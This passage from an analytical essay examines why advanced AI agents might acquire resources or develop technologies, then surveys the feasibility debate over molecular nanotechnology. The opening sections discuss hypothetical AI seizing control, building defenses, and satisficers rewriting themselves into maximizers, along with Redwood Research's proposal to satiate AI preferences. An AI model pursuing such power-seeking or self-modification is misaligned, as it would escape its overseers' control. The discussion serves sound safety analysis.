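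Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems with complicated goals to have a use for everything they can get, because a single unsatisfied goal is enough to give an agent such a use. So is being permanently unsure whether it has succeeded, or wanting to protect something until the end of time. In their example, a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red could spend extra energy making sure that the car is red, and build defenses so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

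This argument is strongest when the agent can take more resources without risking what it already has. Once its main goals are satisfied, even a very weak desire can determine how it uses the remaining resources, because nothing else competes for them. But if the agent has to gamble with what it has, it has a strong reason to be careful, because it could lose what satisfies those goals. Suppose it already has 99 percent of everything it could want, and a failed experiment would destroy it all. Even a perfect result could add only one percentage point, so the agent should go ahead only if it is more than 99 percent sure of success.

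Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) uses similar reasoning to recommend giving AI systems what they want when doing so is harmless and takes few resources. It describes an AI that wants a reward of 1 for each task and would not exchange a guaranteed reward for anything with more than a 1 percent chance of leaving it with 0. If its developers reliably provided the reward, the AI would have no motive to seize control unless it was more confident of succeeding than of getting the reward from them.

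Redwood Research accepts that this would not work on a system that was almost certain it could take over, or on one that also had an ambitious goal that nobody could satisfy with few resources. It could even backfire in the second case. The article compares this to a government that feeds people who are fundamentally opposed to it, which leaves them more time and energy to organize a rebellion.

#### Agents that settle for enough

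In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong considers a different way to limit an agent. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If it values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine, it will be content when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. It doesn't need to make more clips or keep counting.

But Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might turn itself into a maximizer. If reaching its target would take a complicated plan, the easiest solution may be to become an agent that always makes the best available choice and let that agent carry out the plan. One of his readers gives the example of Sally, who has a target of nine paperclips and goes on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she leaves with eight paperclips or is offered nine. If she turns down the nine, she is then offered ten. As a satisficer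 she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would wait for the ten, so its expected total is 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximizer before the coin lands.

The argument shows that some satisficers would have a reason to change, which is less than the title claims. A satisficer that can already meet its target doesn't need to rewrite itself. If it has several acceptable plans, Armstrong's definition doesn't determine which one it will choose, so it may or may not develop a powerful technology.

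Other readers suggest putting the limit inside the utility function, so that each paperclip up to the ninth is worth one unit and further ones are worth nothing. This also deals with a peculiarity of Armstrong's satisficer, which would accept a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, as long as the average came to nine. An agent with this utility function would prefer nine paperclips for certain. But it is still a maximizer, so it would have the same reason as Bostrom's agent to keep checking that it had nine.

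#### Lazy agents

An agent that dislikes effort might avoid large projects, but it might also have a reason to develop labor-saving technology. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, ask what a very lazy person would do if he had a good chance of creating a hard-working servant to do all his work forever. His laziness might well lead him to take that chance.

An agent that dislikes only its own effort can delegate everything to a machine that runs constantly. But if it dislikes all the work and materials that anyone uses on its behalf, it would find such a machine very unattractive. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could reliably train this broader kind of laziness into an AI capable enough to cure cancer. They offer this as a prediction and report no experiment that tests it.

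### Why a singleton might abstain

In a footnote to his 2012 paper, Bostrom gives five reasons why even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped.

An agent may foresee no use for a technology. If the pi agent ruled the world, it would want better computers but would probably have no interest in better perfume. It would need to be fairly confident that perfume research wouldn't help it, since research in one field sometimes turns out to be useful in another.

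Improving a technology may take more resources than the expected benefit justifies. If forks are already 95 percent as good as they can be, the best possible improvement has a multiplier of about 1.05. The break-even rule would then justify using at most 5 percent of the resources available for making forks to improve them.

An agent that strongly discounts the future, valuing a benefit less the later it comes, may find even a very useful technology not worth developing. Suppose a project uses 100 units of resources now and will produce 10 units a year forever, starting next year. At a discount rate of *r* a year, those benefits have a present value of 10/*r* units. This is 200 units at a rate of 5 percent, so the project is worthwhile, but only 50 units at 20 percent, in which case the agent should use its resources for something else.

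Discounting does not rule out all distant projects, however. Bostrom considers whether an agent would find it worthwhile to launch one more space probe 100 million years from now. The resources the probe would collect have almost no present value, but neither do the resources needed to launch it. The same discount factor shrinks both, so it doesn't make the launch a bad investment. Discounting matters much more when an agent has to spend resources long before it benefits.

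The singleton may have a final value that requires it to avoid certain kinds of research. Among humans, ethical concerns contribute to the reluctance to run challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by the research group AI Impacts of seemingly valuable technologies that people gave up, estimates that the lack of such trials for COVID-19 led to 100,000 to one million deaths and cost one to ten trillion dollars.

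The estimate is very rough, and values may not be the whole explanation. AI Impacts' explanation is "asymmetric justice" in research ethics boards, which roughly means that a board can expect more blame for harming a volunteer than for delaying a vaccine that would have saved many other people. Dietary restrictions, which the group lists but has not investigated, are a simpler example. A community that believes eating pork is wrong has no use for a cheaper way to produce pork.

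The singleton may also fear for its own stability. Besides technologies that could help rebels, Bostrom mentions technologies that would make a collapse more destructive, such as an easy way to produce weapons of mass destruction. A world government certain to last could control such a technology, but one that thought it might break up would have to consider what its successors would do with it.

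Finally, the singleton may have made a binding commitment not to develop a technology, and that commitment may still apply after it becomes inconvenient. Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, promise never to develop chemical weapons, although they can withdraw from the treaty. A singleton might have made a similar promise to its rivals before it became a singleton. Bostrom suggests elsewhere in the paper that an agent could make its promises credible by adopting a new final goal of keeping them and letting others verify the change. It would then want to keep its promises even when nobody could punish it for breaking them.

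AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected to benefit substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect the actor. One is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, where opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held up the experiments needed before anyone could use it. Another is nuclear power, where local protests in some countries grew into national movements. AI Impacts estimates that each year this cost between one and ten billion dollars and caused between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths.

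These cases show that a large incentive doesn't always lead people to develop a technology. They don't show how often people resist, since the project looks specifically for cases in which they did. Also, none of the actors were singletons. For example, some countries gave up nuclear power while others kept it.

### Rivals

An agent has some reasons to develop technology only because it has rivals. Bostrom gives the example of unwanted arms races. Suppose two agents, A and B, are competing for resources worth 100 units, and each can develop a weapon for 20. If neither develops it, they get 50 each. If only one does, it takes 90 and leaves the other with 10. If both do, they are evenly matched and still get 50 each, but each has spent 20 on a weapon. The table shows what each has left after any spending on weapons.

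| | B abstains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 10, B: 70 |
| A develops | A: 70, B: 10 | A: 30, B: 30 |

A and B are each 20 units better off developing the weapon, whatever the other does. If they can't make a binding agreement, both will develop it and each will end up with 30 units instead of 50. A singleton would already have all 100 units and would have no reason to spend any on the weapon. Grace describes a similar result in a courtroom, where brilliant artificial prosecutors face equally brilliant artificial defense lawyers and nobody is better off.

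In other situations, having rivals makes an agent less willing to do research. Suppose that a new technique would take resources worth 20 units to develop and would be worth 15 units to each of two agents, and that neither could keep it secret. A singleton with both agents' interests would develop it, since the total benefit of 30 units is more than 20. But either agent would lose 5 units by developing it alone, so each would prefer to let the other do it.

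An agent may also be able to buy what it needs. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary modern American. Alice might spend a whole day fetching water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Most of the difference comes from technology that other people developed and Bob can buy. Even a very capable individual would find it hard to replace that technology through private research. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had some of the best scientists in the world and still took 100,000 people several years.

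Grace therefore expects an AI only somewhat more capable than a person to take part in the economy instead of building up its own stock of technology. It would still have a reason to want better tools, but buying them would usually cost less than inventing them. This would be less true of a system that could do the work of a whole society, or one that needed something nobody would sell it.

Rivals can also make a technology less useful. Bostrom notes that if other agents have already claimed all the accessible resources in space, a late starter may have nothing left to colonize, and therefore much less reason to develop von Neumann probes. An agent that openly works on a weapon may also provoke its rivals to attack before the weapon is ready.

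The two agents in the arms race would each gain 20 units by agreeing not to develop the weapon, but each could gain another 20 by secretly breaking the agreement. Bostrom suggests that agents that can transparently change their own goals could use this ability to enforce deals with one another. If A and B could both verifiably adopt the goal of keeping the agreement, they could forgo the weapon and keep their 50 units each.

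## Molecular nanotechnology as general-purpose manufacturing

General-purpose manufacturing equipment can make a very wide range of products, including more such equipment, from common inputs. A better loom helps only agents that want cloth, but an agent that developed general-purpose equipment could spread its research effort over everything it later wanted to make. It could also start the research before it knew what all of those things would be.

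Human industry as a whole is already a general-purpose manufacturing system. Mines, refineries, machine shops and chip factories together make nearly everything people use, including more mines and chip factories. But they are spread across the planet and need an enormous workforce. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for doing similar work with equipment that might fit on a desk. Nobody has built such equipment, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that reviewed the subject, found no scientific consensus on whether anyone could.

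### From Feynman to *Nanosystems*

In December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture at Caltech, which the institute's magazine printed as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). He asked how far people could shrink the things they make without breaking any known physical law. His scheme for building tiny machines began with the remote-controlled hands that nuclear workers used to handle radioactive material. An operator would use hands a quarter of normal size to make quarter-size tools, use those tools to make hands a sixteenth of normal size, and so on. If each set of hands made ten smaller sets, six stages would produce a million sets at about 1/4,000 scale.

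Feynman calculated that a billion lathes of that size would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe, so he could have "a billion tiny factories" working at once and pay almost nothing for materials. He also foresaw that each stage would have to improve the accuracy of its tools, or errors would build up, and that very small parts would stick together, so that a nut would not fall off its bolt. Later in the lecture, he considered arranging individual atoms and saw nothing in physics to prevent it, as long as the arrangement was chemically stable. People often call this lecture the origin of nanotechnology, although *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey, 2008) examines how influential it was.

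Eric Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981) started with molecules and worked up, rather than starting with large machines and working down as Feynman had. Drexler argued that once people could design proteins, they could use them to build molecular machinery. This machinery would hold reactive groups, the parts of molecules that form new bonds, in position with atomic precision.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to general readers. In the later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), he describes all technology, from chipping flint for arrowheads to machining aluminum for spaceships, as a way of arranging atoms. The book's central device is the assembler, a microscopic machine that would bond molecules together in programmed patterns and could build copies of itself.

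*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) includes an early design for a replicator of about a billion atoms. It would float in a bath of special chemicals and build a copy inside itself in less than 15 minutes. Forty doublings would take less than ten hours and turn one replicator into about a trillion. If made of carbon, they would together weigh about a fiftieth of a gram.

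Drexler worked out the engineering in much more detail in his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the book that followed, *Nanosystems* (1992). The book has chapters on scaling laws, errors, energy loss and the uncertain position of vibrating parts. It covers a narrower range of materials and products than *Engines of Creation* because Drexler wanted to argue only for machines he could analyze with established physics.

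### Assemblers, nanofactories and nanomaterials

These proposals are easy to confuse with each other and with the nanotechnology that companies sell today. In ordinary use, "nanotechnology" covers almost any work with structures a few billionths of a meter across, including carbon nanotubes and microscopes that can push single atoms around a surface. Open Philanthropy excludes both from atomically precise manufacturing because neither is a programmable way to make large objects. A general-purpose factory might produce very strong carbon fiber, but having the fiber doesn't give anyone the ability to make other products.

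"Molecular nanotechnology" is the older and looser term. Open Philanthropy associates it with *Engines of Creation* and its small, mobile assemblers. As Freitas and Merkle point out, Drexler wrote in the book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". But the book also has a section heading about "universal assemblers", and some critics took Drexler to be promising a machine that could make any possible object.

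Atomically precise manufacturing, as described in *Nanosystems*, uses a factory instead of a swarm. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler pictures a "nanofactory" the size of a desktop machine or larger. It would contain huge numbers of tiny devices, each fixed in place and specialized for one job. None of them could copy itself, just as a welding robot on a car assembly line can't build another welding robot. Only the factory as a whole could make all the parts for a second factory. Drexler says that the popular fear of "gray goo", in which self-copying machines eat the living world, therefore does not apply to such equipment, though someone could still deliberately use a nanofactory to make dangerous products.

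Bostrom was interested in molecular nanotechnology as a manufacturing technology, so a nanofactory would suit his argument at least as well as a swarm of assemblers.

### From molecules to a finished product

The system in *Nanosystems*, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, would make a one-kilogram object about 20 centimeters across in roughly an hour. The work would go through these steps:

1. Feedstock: small organic molecules arrive in solution. Sorting devices at the factory's edge bind the right ones, turn them to face the right way and pass them inside.
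2. Controlled bonding: a device carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece and holds it there until it bonds.
3. Small parts: rows of these devices work like a mill, with each station repeating a single operation on whatever the conveyor brings. They turn out standard blocks up to a thousandth of a millimeter across.
4. Larger assemblies: programmable arms join the blocks into components, and larger arms join those components into bigger ones.
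5. Finished product: the largest arms fit the last few pieces together.

The second step, mechanosynthesis, is the part of the proposal that differs most from ordinary chemistry. In a flask, molecules drift until they collide, and a chemist can influence which ones react but can't choose where each one goes. A nanofactory would control where they meet. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler compares this with the ribosome, a structure in living cells that builds proteins by positioning molecular building blocks one at a time, in an order set by a strand of RNA. He warns against imagining tiny fingers that pick up atoms, because the bonds would still have to form through chemical reactions.

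Convergent assembly joins small parts into larger ones, stage after stage. Drexler illustrates it with a car built from a thousand pieces, each built from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to the car, because a thousand to the tenth power is 10³⁰ and a car contains only about 10²⁸ atoms.

*Nanosystems* describes the architecture of such a factory but does not give a complete design. A later paper, *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, notes that many authors had considered one or more of the steps but none had described a complete factory system.

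### Range, precision, speed and self-copying

Four properties would make a nanofactory useful for many goals.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that nanofactories could make products that match or outperform everything modern industry makes, using mainly common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. A 2015 computer processor contained about a third of all non-radioactive elements, but manufacturers had often chosen them to suit their fabrication methods, and Drexler thinks far fewer would be enough.

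The factory would be general-purpose only because it contained many kinds of specialized device. A device that handles one kind of molecule efficiently would be poor at handling others. The factory could make only what its programming language could describe. Because it would work by chemistry, it could not turn carbon into gold, so an agent that wanted gold rings would still have to find gold.

Precision is difficult because atoms never stop vibrating. For a part held in place by a structure of stiffness *s*, the typical displacement is:

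x = √(kT / s)

With Drexler's figure of 20 newtons per meter and a temperature of 300 kelvin, *x* is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ meters. Drexler estimates that a device can typically tolerate a displacement about ten times larger, and that vibrations exceeding this would be extremely rare. He gives an error rate of about one in 10¹⁵ operations as an example of what good design could achieve. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at that rate, if each operation placed one atom, about fifty billion would end up in the wrong place. A nanofactory would therefore have to keep working despite defects, as Drexler acknowledges.

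Molecular nanotechnology would produce parts that are nearly identical and materials with very few flaws. Flaws make diamond and similar solids break long before their bonds should fail. Open Philanthropy's list of the capabilities Drexler proposed in *Nanosystems* includes components with a tensile strength above 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals, well over ten times that of strong steel wire.

The case for speed rests on a simple scaling rule. If a machine of length *L* moves its parts at speed *v*, and each cycle moves them about the machine's own length, the number of cycles per second is:

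f ≈ v / L

Drexler argues that natural speeds of motion don't depend on size. A one-meter arm moving at one meter per second completes about one cycle a second, while an arm a millionth of a meter long, moving at the same speed, could complete about a million. Since each machine handles parts in proportion to its own size, a kilogram of the tiny arms could process about a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of the large ones.

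This does not make the whole factory a million times faster, because the last pieces of a large product are large, and large arms have to join them at ordinary speeds. Drexler concludes that a full system would produce about as much per unit of mass as the final assembly stage in a conventional factory. The benefit is that the earlier stages would need very little machinery. If each stage works at a tenth of the scale of the next, it needs only a tenth as much equipment to keep up, so all the earlier stages together would weigh about a ninth as much as the last one.

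Living things follow a similar but weaker pattern. Freitas and Merkle find that the time an organism takes to reproduce rises with about the fourth root of its mass, so an organism 10,000 times lighter reproduces about ten times as fast.

A factory would be worth much more if it could make more factories. Drexler estimates that a device moving molecules spaced a nanometer apart at ten centimeters a second could perform about 100 million reactions a second. He cuts this to one million to allow for the rest of the system. Open Philanthropy reports that, on that basis, a meter-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, "given adequate energy inputs and cooling". The one-kilogram system in *Nanosystems* would take about an hour.

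Self-copying isn't much use unless the system can also make a wide range of other things. A culture of bacteria can double in hours, for example, but it can't build structures such as bridges.

### A gram that doubles every day

Even a far slower machine would multiply quickly. If equipment with a starting mass of *M₀* doubles in time *T*, its mass after time *t* is:

M = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

One gram that doubles every day passes a kilogram after 10 days, a tonne after 20 and a billion tonnes after 50, if there is enough matter and energy and the waste heat can escape.

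To find out which of these runs short first, suppose the equipment makes itself from carbon it takes from the air. Turning carbon dioxide back into solid carbon takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, as much as burning the carbon releases. Drexler suggests a nanofactory might need five or ten times the theoretical minimum, so 200 megajoules per kilogram is a reasonable guess. The table shows the average power the equipment would need on particular days.

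| Day | Mass at the end of the day | Power needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 kilogram | 1.2 kilowatts | a toaster |
| 20 | 1 tonne | 1.2 megawatts | a wind turbine |
| 30 | 1,100 tonnes | 1.2 gigawatts | a large nuclear reactor |
| 40 | 1.1 million tonnes | 1.3 terawatts | about a third of the world's electricity |
| 50 | 1.1 billion tonnes | 1,300 terawatts | over 60 times all the energy people use |

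On these assumptions, energy is the first serious limit. The atmosphere holds more than 800 billion tonnes of carbon, so a billion tonnes of equipment would use only a little of it. But around the thirtieth day, the owner would need a power station, and the equipment could keep doubling only if it built its own power supply at the same pace. On the 58th day, it would need more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and after that it could grow only as fast as it gained new sources of energy.

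Waste heat limits how quickly each kilogram can copy itself. Of the 200 megajoules, about 33 are stored in the new equipment and the rest becomes heat. At one doubling a day, each kilogram gives off about 1.9 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, it gives off about 170 kilowatts, enough to boil away nearly four liters of water a minute. Drexler's condition about cooling is therefore demanding.

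Matter could still run out before energy in some settings. The floating replicators of the early design depend on their chemical bath and would have to stop when it was used up, however much sunlight there was.

### What different agents would do with it

Drexler estimates that computers made by atomically precise manufacturing could do the same calculations with about a millionth of the power. With a fixed energy supply, the agent that computes digits of pi could then do about a million times as much computing. It could also use the nanofactory to build solar cells and cooling systems for the new machines.

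How much molecular nanotechnology would help the paperclip agent depends on how much steel the agent can reach. If it has only its 1,000 kilograms of wire, an ordinary bending machine could turn that into a million clips within days, and atomic precision would add almost nothing. To use large deposits of ore, the agent would need mines, furnaces, power stations and many more bending machines, and equipment that can make all of these and copy itself would be the quickest way to get them. Whether the agent could also use fewer atoms per clip depends on its goal. If only steel clips count, a one-gram clip will always need about a gram of steel, but if carbon clips count, the agent could use a lighter and stiffer material.

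The forest agent has a narrower use for a nanofactory. It could make fire sensors, pumps and pest traps, but it can't use the forest as a source of carbon. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, think the largest environmental benefit might come from cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These could also protect the forest from climate change. They expect nanotechnology to help much less with species loss, because its main causes are habitat destruction and pollution from livestock farming. If other agents have nanofactories too, the forest agent may wish that nobody had invented them, since agents that don't care about the forest could find its trees a convenient raw material.

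Umbrello and Baum call atomically precise manufacturing a "generic" technology because it would probably develop in many sectors at once. They consider general wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel. But they doubt that greater material wealth would add much to human happiness, citing a psychologist's estimate that material conditions account for at most about 10 percent of it. They say relationships and a sense of meaning matter more, and a nanofactory could not make either.

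Molecular nanotechnology can be even less useful for keeping a promise. Suppose an agent's only goal is to keep its promise not to open a sealed letter. It has to leave the letter alone, and no product will make that easier. If it feared that someone might force it to open the letter, it might want a safe, but an ordinary steel one would probably do. By contrast, an agent that had promised to build ten thousand houses would find a nanofactory extremely useful. A nanofactory's usefulness depends on how much physical work the goal requires.

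### Space probes and "some alternative still more capable"

Bostrom allows for designs other than Drexler's. He says only that molecular nanotechnology, "or some alternative still more capable physical manufacturing technology", "seems potentially very useful". His claim would therefore still hold if a future agent discovered something better and wanted that instead. Taken literally, the wording doesn't cover less capable alternatives, such as a factory that works well but can't place atoms exactly. The same reasoning applies to such a factory, but more weakly, because an agent would gain less by building it.

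His other example, the von Neumann probe, needs general-purpose manufacturing of some kind. Because a probe at another star could not get parts from home, it would have to use local rock, ice and gas to make a complete new spacecraft, including the engine, the computers and the equipment for making the next probe.

A small factory would greatly reduce the energy needed for such a journey. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station would produce in about five days. If the probe had to carry a robot factory weighing 1,000 tonnes, the same station would take more than 14,000 years, not counting the fuel for slowing down.

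Copying speed, however, would hardly affect how fast the probes spread. The nearest star is about 4.2 light-years away, so the trip would take about 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light. A probe that took a year to copy itself on arrival would be only about 2 percent slower than one that took an hour. As probes colonize the nearby stars, only those at the frontier would have anywhere new to go. Bostrom's sphere of colonized space would therefore not keep doubling at a fixed rate, and he expects it to gain resources in irregular spurts as probes reach new solar systems and galaxies.

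### Slower routes

An agent could also get general-purpose manufacturing by improving existing industry. *The Industrial Explosion*, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought, describes how this might happen in three stages once AI can do human intellectual work.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. People might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch and advise them as they worked. The AI would also coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers produce up to twice as much as the average worker, the best firms about three times as much as the average firm, and output might double again if people moved from office work to manual jobs. Multiplying these gains may count some of them twice, because good workers are part of what makes the best firms productive. The gain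 also happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

The second stage replaces the workers with robots. A single robot probably couldn't build another, but a network of automated factories could build more robots and more factories. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, although it also says "a few years" in an appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

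One of its calculations uses American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that output went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night under better management could shorten this. The other calculation is for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Forethought then raises the estimate to between one and two years to account for building the new factories, which would be very expensive to rush. Cheap AI labor lowers it to about a year or less.

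Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If robots improve at the same rate as the overall economy, it would take three doublings.

Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. Thirty doublings would then take about six years, instead of thirty years at a constant rate. The first six would take four and a half years. Even if no doubling took less than six weeks, the total would still be just under eight years. Thirty doublings would turn 100,000 humanoid robots, more than Forethought thinks anyone has built so far, into about 100 trillion. That is roughly how many robots the Earth could support if each used as much power as a human body and together they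 used 5 percent of the sunlight.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Forethought expects engineers to turn to smaller and smaller machines because small things are quicker to build. To estimate the maximum growth rate, it looks at how fast animals reproduce. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. It leaves out bacteria, which are faster, because they may be too simple to rebuild an economy. Its upper limit is one doubling every few days or weeks, which is hundreds of times slower than Drexler's one-kilogram system. Drexler's figures come from an analysis of machines that nobody has built. Forethought's come from real animals, though evolution did not select them to reproduce as fast as physics allows.

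The forecast also assumes that robots could eventually do every physical job better than people, and that governments and the public would let the expansion continue, though Forethought says people might choose to stop at any stage. It guesses that shortages of raw materials would not slow growth for long, and expects energy to be the final limit. It is less sure about other equipment, such as mines and chip factories, which could slow everything else down if they don't get cheaper as quickly as robots do. The order of the stages is uncertain too, since AI systems might develop advanced nanotechnology before robots had multiplied very far.

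An agent with a network of robot factories could already make a wide range of products, including more factories. The paperclip agent might be content with that for a long time and use its steel to build more wire mills. The pi agent would have a stronger reason to develop atomically precise manufacturing, because it could then get much more computing from the same power supply.

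## Whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible, and whether the argument needs it

An agent can benefit from a nanofactory only if it is possible to build one. Drexler thinks his calculations show that it is. Many chemists and physicists disagree, or think that nobody can tell yet. His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes.

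### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 got him started in nanotechnology. In 2001, he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

Smalley called his two objections the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. Forming a bond disturbs several nearby atoms as well as the two that join, so he thought a machine would need a separate finger to control each of those atoms. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and they wouldn't all fit in a space about a nanometer across. And if an atom stuck to a finger firmly enough to be carried, it might not come off.

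Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three more letters between him and Smalley. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers. His devices would move whole reactive molecules into position, and the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbors. Enzymes also work without gripping each atom separately.

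An illustration printed with the letters shows how a device might release a small carbon group after bonding it to a workpiece. A double bond still joins the group to the device, so the device twists a quarter turn to break half of the double bond, then pulls away to break the rest.

On the comparison with enzymes, Smalley agreed that they can do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water and so can't make steel, copper, crystals of silicon or most other materials that modern technology depends on. The claim about water was a little too strong, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. But no enzyme makes steel, and Smalley asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead.

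Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would carry molecules, as water does in a cell. Groups of atoms fixed around the reaction site could imitate some of water's other effects. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would also prevent most unwanted reactions.

In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. An atom's position has three coordinates, so a reaction that involves 20 atoms has 60. A machine that moves and turns a molecule as a single object controls only six of them, three for its position and three for its orientation. The forces between the atoms determine the other 54. Smalley thought these forces would rarely produce the arrangement the designer wanted. Drexler thought they would do so reliably if the designer chose the right molecules, and that if one reaction failed,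 the designer could choose another.

So the disagreement was mainly about how many reactions would work. Smalley expected "a very, very short list". A short list might still be enough, since ribosomes make every protein in the body by repeating essentially one reaction. But the reactions on it would have to be able to build a wide range of useful things, including the factory's own parts.

Neither man showed whether this was possible. Drexler referred Smalley to the analysis in *Nanosystems* and to computer studies, but he cited no experiment in which a machine had built something by this method. Smalley did not show where any of the proposed reactions would go wrong. He wrote that Drexler, by failing to provide a working strategy, had implicitly admitted that the idea couldn't work. That doesn't follow, although the lack of a working strategy was a good reason to doubt that anyone would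 build a nanofactory soon.

### The reviews of 2006 and 2015

A committee of the US National Research Council took up the question at the request of Congress. It held a workshop of experts in February 2005 to examine the evidence, according to *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in the council's review of the federal nanotechnology program.

According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them to predict what a factory could do. It concluded that nobody could yet predict the range of possible reactions, the error rate, the speed or the energy efficiency. These properties determine whether a nanofactory would be worth having, so even if some kind of nanofactory is possible, it might not be much better than an ordinary factory.

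The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presents this as encouragement. But the passage it quotes also says that no experiments appeared to exist that could support predictions about reliability.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was more dismissive in 2004, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the society's report dealt with the subject. Those pages seemed to be about the small, mobile assemblers described in *Engines of Creation*, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to a nanofactory.

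Open Philanthropy called its 2015 investigation "shallow" and did not try to judge the technical arguments. It relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler and another advocate, Chris Phoenix. The five generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that anyone could get from soft, biological machinery to the hard machinery in *Nanosystems*. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed said that the letters between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter.

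The interviewees also disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the goal was feasible and how to reach it. Jones thought the main reason was that the science is hard. Slow progress is only weak evidence against Drexler's design if he is right, because hardly anyone has tried to build it. It is stronger evidence if Jones is right, because much ordinary research on nanoscale machinery has run into the same difficulties.

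In 2015, Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, but he thought a well-organized project might possibly produce one in that time. No one built one in those ten years, but this is little evidence about what a dedicated project could have done. Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop a nanofactory in 2015, even though the US government planned to spend more than $1.5 billion that year on nanotechnology in general.

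### What ribosomes prove

Yudkowsky and Soares start from machines that already exist. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of their online supplement, describes algae as solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimeter across that can copy themselves in less than a day. Ribosomes inside the algae build molecular machines from instructions.

The instructions are strands of RNA, which the cell copies from its DNA. Each group of three letters specifies one of about 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or marks the end of the chain. The finished chain then folds into a working part. One such part, kinesin, carries cargo along fibers in the cell at up to 200 steps a second. Another, ATP synthase, contains a rotor that turns somewhat like a water wheel and helps supply the cell with energy.

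Proteins also help make things that aren't protein, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares think an engineer could use ribosomes to make protein tools, use those to make smaller and more precise tools, and eventually build with much stronger materials.

They regard biology as a lower bound on what is possible, since evolution is a slow and poor designer. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 percent has only a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes about 768 generations. Evolution is also unlikely to produce several changes together if each is useless without the others. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up again, a detour inherited from fish that an engineer could avoid.

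Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the weakness of protein. Covalent bonds, the strong kind that hold diamond together, link the atoms along a protein's chain, but the forces that hold the chain in its folded shape are mostly much weaker. They argue that this weakness made proteins easier to evolve, because small changes often produce something that still works. An engineer would not have to accept the same trade-off. But weak forces are also useful, because an enzyme has to hold a molecule during a reaction and then release it, which would be harder with covalent bonds.

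The argument from biology shows that microscopic machines can follow instructions and copy themselves, but it gives less support to the particular abilities that Drexler claims for them. The table compares his proposals with typical figures for living cells.

| | Living cells | Drexler's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Building steps per second | up to about 20 for a bacterial ribosome | over a million for each device |
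| Errors | roughly one in 1,000 to 10,000 amino acids | perhaps one in 10¹⁵ operations |
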